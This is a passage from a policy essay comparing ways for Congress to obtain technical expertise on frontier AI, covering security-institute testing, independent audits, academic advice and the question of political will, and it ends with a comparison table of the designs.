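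Congress could afford even $100 million, which is about an eighth of GAO's 2026 appropriation. Choosing whether to spend the first few million on assessors or testers is harder, and the sponsors haven't decided.

### Leaving the tests to an AI security institute

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test frontier models, and no legislative office is likely to match the British institute's staff or early access to models soon. Good testers are scarce, and a second public team would compete with the first for them. Developers can also reasonably prefer to show an unreleased model to one body that knows how to protect it. On this view, a legislature should write the institute's mandate, fund it adequately and question its director regularly.

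In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put the American institute into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte is also the Republican sponsor of the Congressional Office of Technology, so he evidently doesn't think Congress has to choose between the two.

The weakness is that the institute answers to the executive. The Trump administration has already stopped the American institute from publishing its assessments. A government that wants a developer's investment or help with defense may not want its testers to embarrass the company, and the legislature would then be the last to learn of a problem.

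A law could reduce this dependence by requiring the institute to send its results to named committees, in confidence where necessary, whether or not ministers agreed. GAO could then audit how the institute had chosen its tests. The committees would still need staff who could understand the results, but four technical people could do that. This alternative has the strongest case, provided that lawmakers write the duty to report into the statute.

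### Requiring audits by outside firms

A legislature could instead make developers hire independent auditors and let members read the reports. Companies already accept independent audits of their accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report.

Audit firms can pay higher salaries than any parliament could, and a contract can give them access to training records and internal models. This costs the public very little, and because every developer has to undergo an audit, scrutiny doesn't have to wait for a scandal. Companies also have less to fear from an auditor bound by confidentiality than from a committee that might make their files public.

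But the auditor's client is the company it examines. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and the company collapsed the following year. This conflict of interest could be worse in AI, where an audit firm might have only five or six possible clients and would depend heavily on keeping each one.

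The company may also control what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack. Accountants have long-established standards for deciding whether a company's books are accurate, but nobody has comparable standards for deciding whether a model is safe. An auditor could therefore fulfill its contract and still miss important safety problems.

After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to their clients. An AI law could go further by collecting a fee from every developer and having a public body assign the auditors. Legislators would then receive reports from auditors whom the developer paid for but did not choose. These audits would be useful, but the law would also have to specify what the auditors must examine, and lawmakers would need technical advice to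 write that part.

### Relying on universities and academies

Universities employ experts on every subject a committee might raise, and Congress can't destroy that expertise by cutting one budget line. National academies can assemble well-known scientists whom both parties find hard to dismiss. Cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice results without any standing office in Congress. Transformer reports that Canada relies partly on this model for AI, with about a dozen experts who regularly advise policymakers.

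Congress has turned to an academy for advice before. In 1969, while Congress was considering what became the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the National Academy of Sciences wrote a report on technology assessment for a House committee. After receiving the report, Congress still decided that it needed its own office.

One reason the academies can't simply replace such an office is that, as Graves and Schuman note, their reports tend to seek consensus, whereas OTA laid out alternatives. Consensus is valuable on a settled scientific question, but respected researchers disagree sharply about the risks of frontier AI, so a committee might produce only a mild statement that everyone could sign.

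Access is a bigger obstacle. The cryptographers had proofs to check, but a professor has no right to see a developer's training records. Some of the best-qualified professors also consult for developers or depend on them for computing power. Universities are a good source of reviewers, contractors and new test methods, but someone in the legislature still has to decide what to ask them, notice who pays them, and turn their answers into questions for a hearing.

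### Whether Congress lacks will or knowledge

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that a shortage of designs is the problem. He points out in Transformer that Congress can give its support agencies any size and shape it likes, but he doesn't think its members want to. Voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more, even if they know how more staff would help.

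A good deal of evidence supports his view. A House committee on modernizing Congress recommended a statute for STAA in its final report, and the biotechnology commission is still looking for someone to sponsor one. Roll Call's *'A forever project'* (2026) reports that the House panel that took over the modernization work counts 71 of more than 200 recommendations as fully implemented. Those 71 include an easier way to add cosponsors to bills, but staffing levels remain among the big, difficult questions. A lack of expertise did not stop members from asking OpenAI 23 detailed questions after the Hugging Face hack, but they lacked a majority willing to compel the answers.

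Kosar thinks Congress should hire its own technical people. He welcomes privately funded fellows but asks why Congress should rely on the technology industry for "brain power" that it could pay for. Others who think the problem is mainly a lack of political will might go further and postpone any new office, looking first for one committee chair willing to subpoena one developer. That would cost almost nothing and could start in January.

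But the same Transformer article contains evidence against Kosar. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional aides increasingly tell him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Those offices have the will to act but don't know what to do. Representative Sam Liccardo has said that Congress must "dramatically increase" its knowledge to legislate meaningfully, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

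Kosar's view explains well why OTA has stayed closed for 31 years, but it is a weaker reason to hold back now, because political will and knowledge affect each other. A committee chair is more likely to risk a fight with a developer if an adviser she trusts can tell her which record to demand and what it would prove. The cheapest designs, committee experts and a small team at GAO, would provide that advice before most of Congress becomes enthusiastic.

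### The designs compared

The entry for the Congressional Office of Technology assumes that its sponsors have kept the main provisions of their 2023 bill.

| Design | Access to developers' records | Testing | Speed | Use by members | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology | Subpoena by a Board split between the parties | Mostly through contractors | Two weeks for questions; long studies still slow | Better, since any member may ask | Weak: a small agency with its own budget line |
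| Tech FUTURES Act | No new power | No money set aside for it | No deadline | Better, since any member may ask | Better, though the funding is unclear |
| Tech CONNECT Act | Information from agencies only | None | Quick referrals and briefings | Better | Weak: either chamber can remove the adviser |
| Committee experts | Good if the chair will issue a subpoena | Very little | Fast | Mostly one committee each | Weak: many leave with the chair |
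| AI security institute | Good, but mostly by developers' consent | Best | Fast if testing starts before release | Poor unless a law requires it to report | Depends on the executive |
| Outside audits | Good if a law sets the scope | Good | Yearly, unless a law requires more | Any member can read the reports | Good while the law lasts |
| Universities and academies | Whatever developers choose to share | Mostly public models | Usually slow; fast for published proofs | Depends on who asks | Good: no single office to close |
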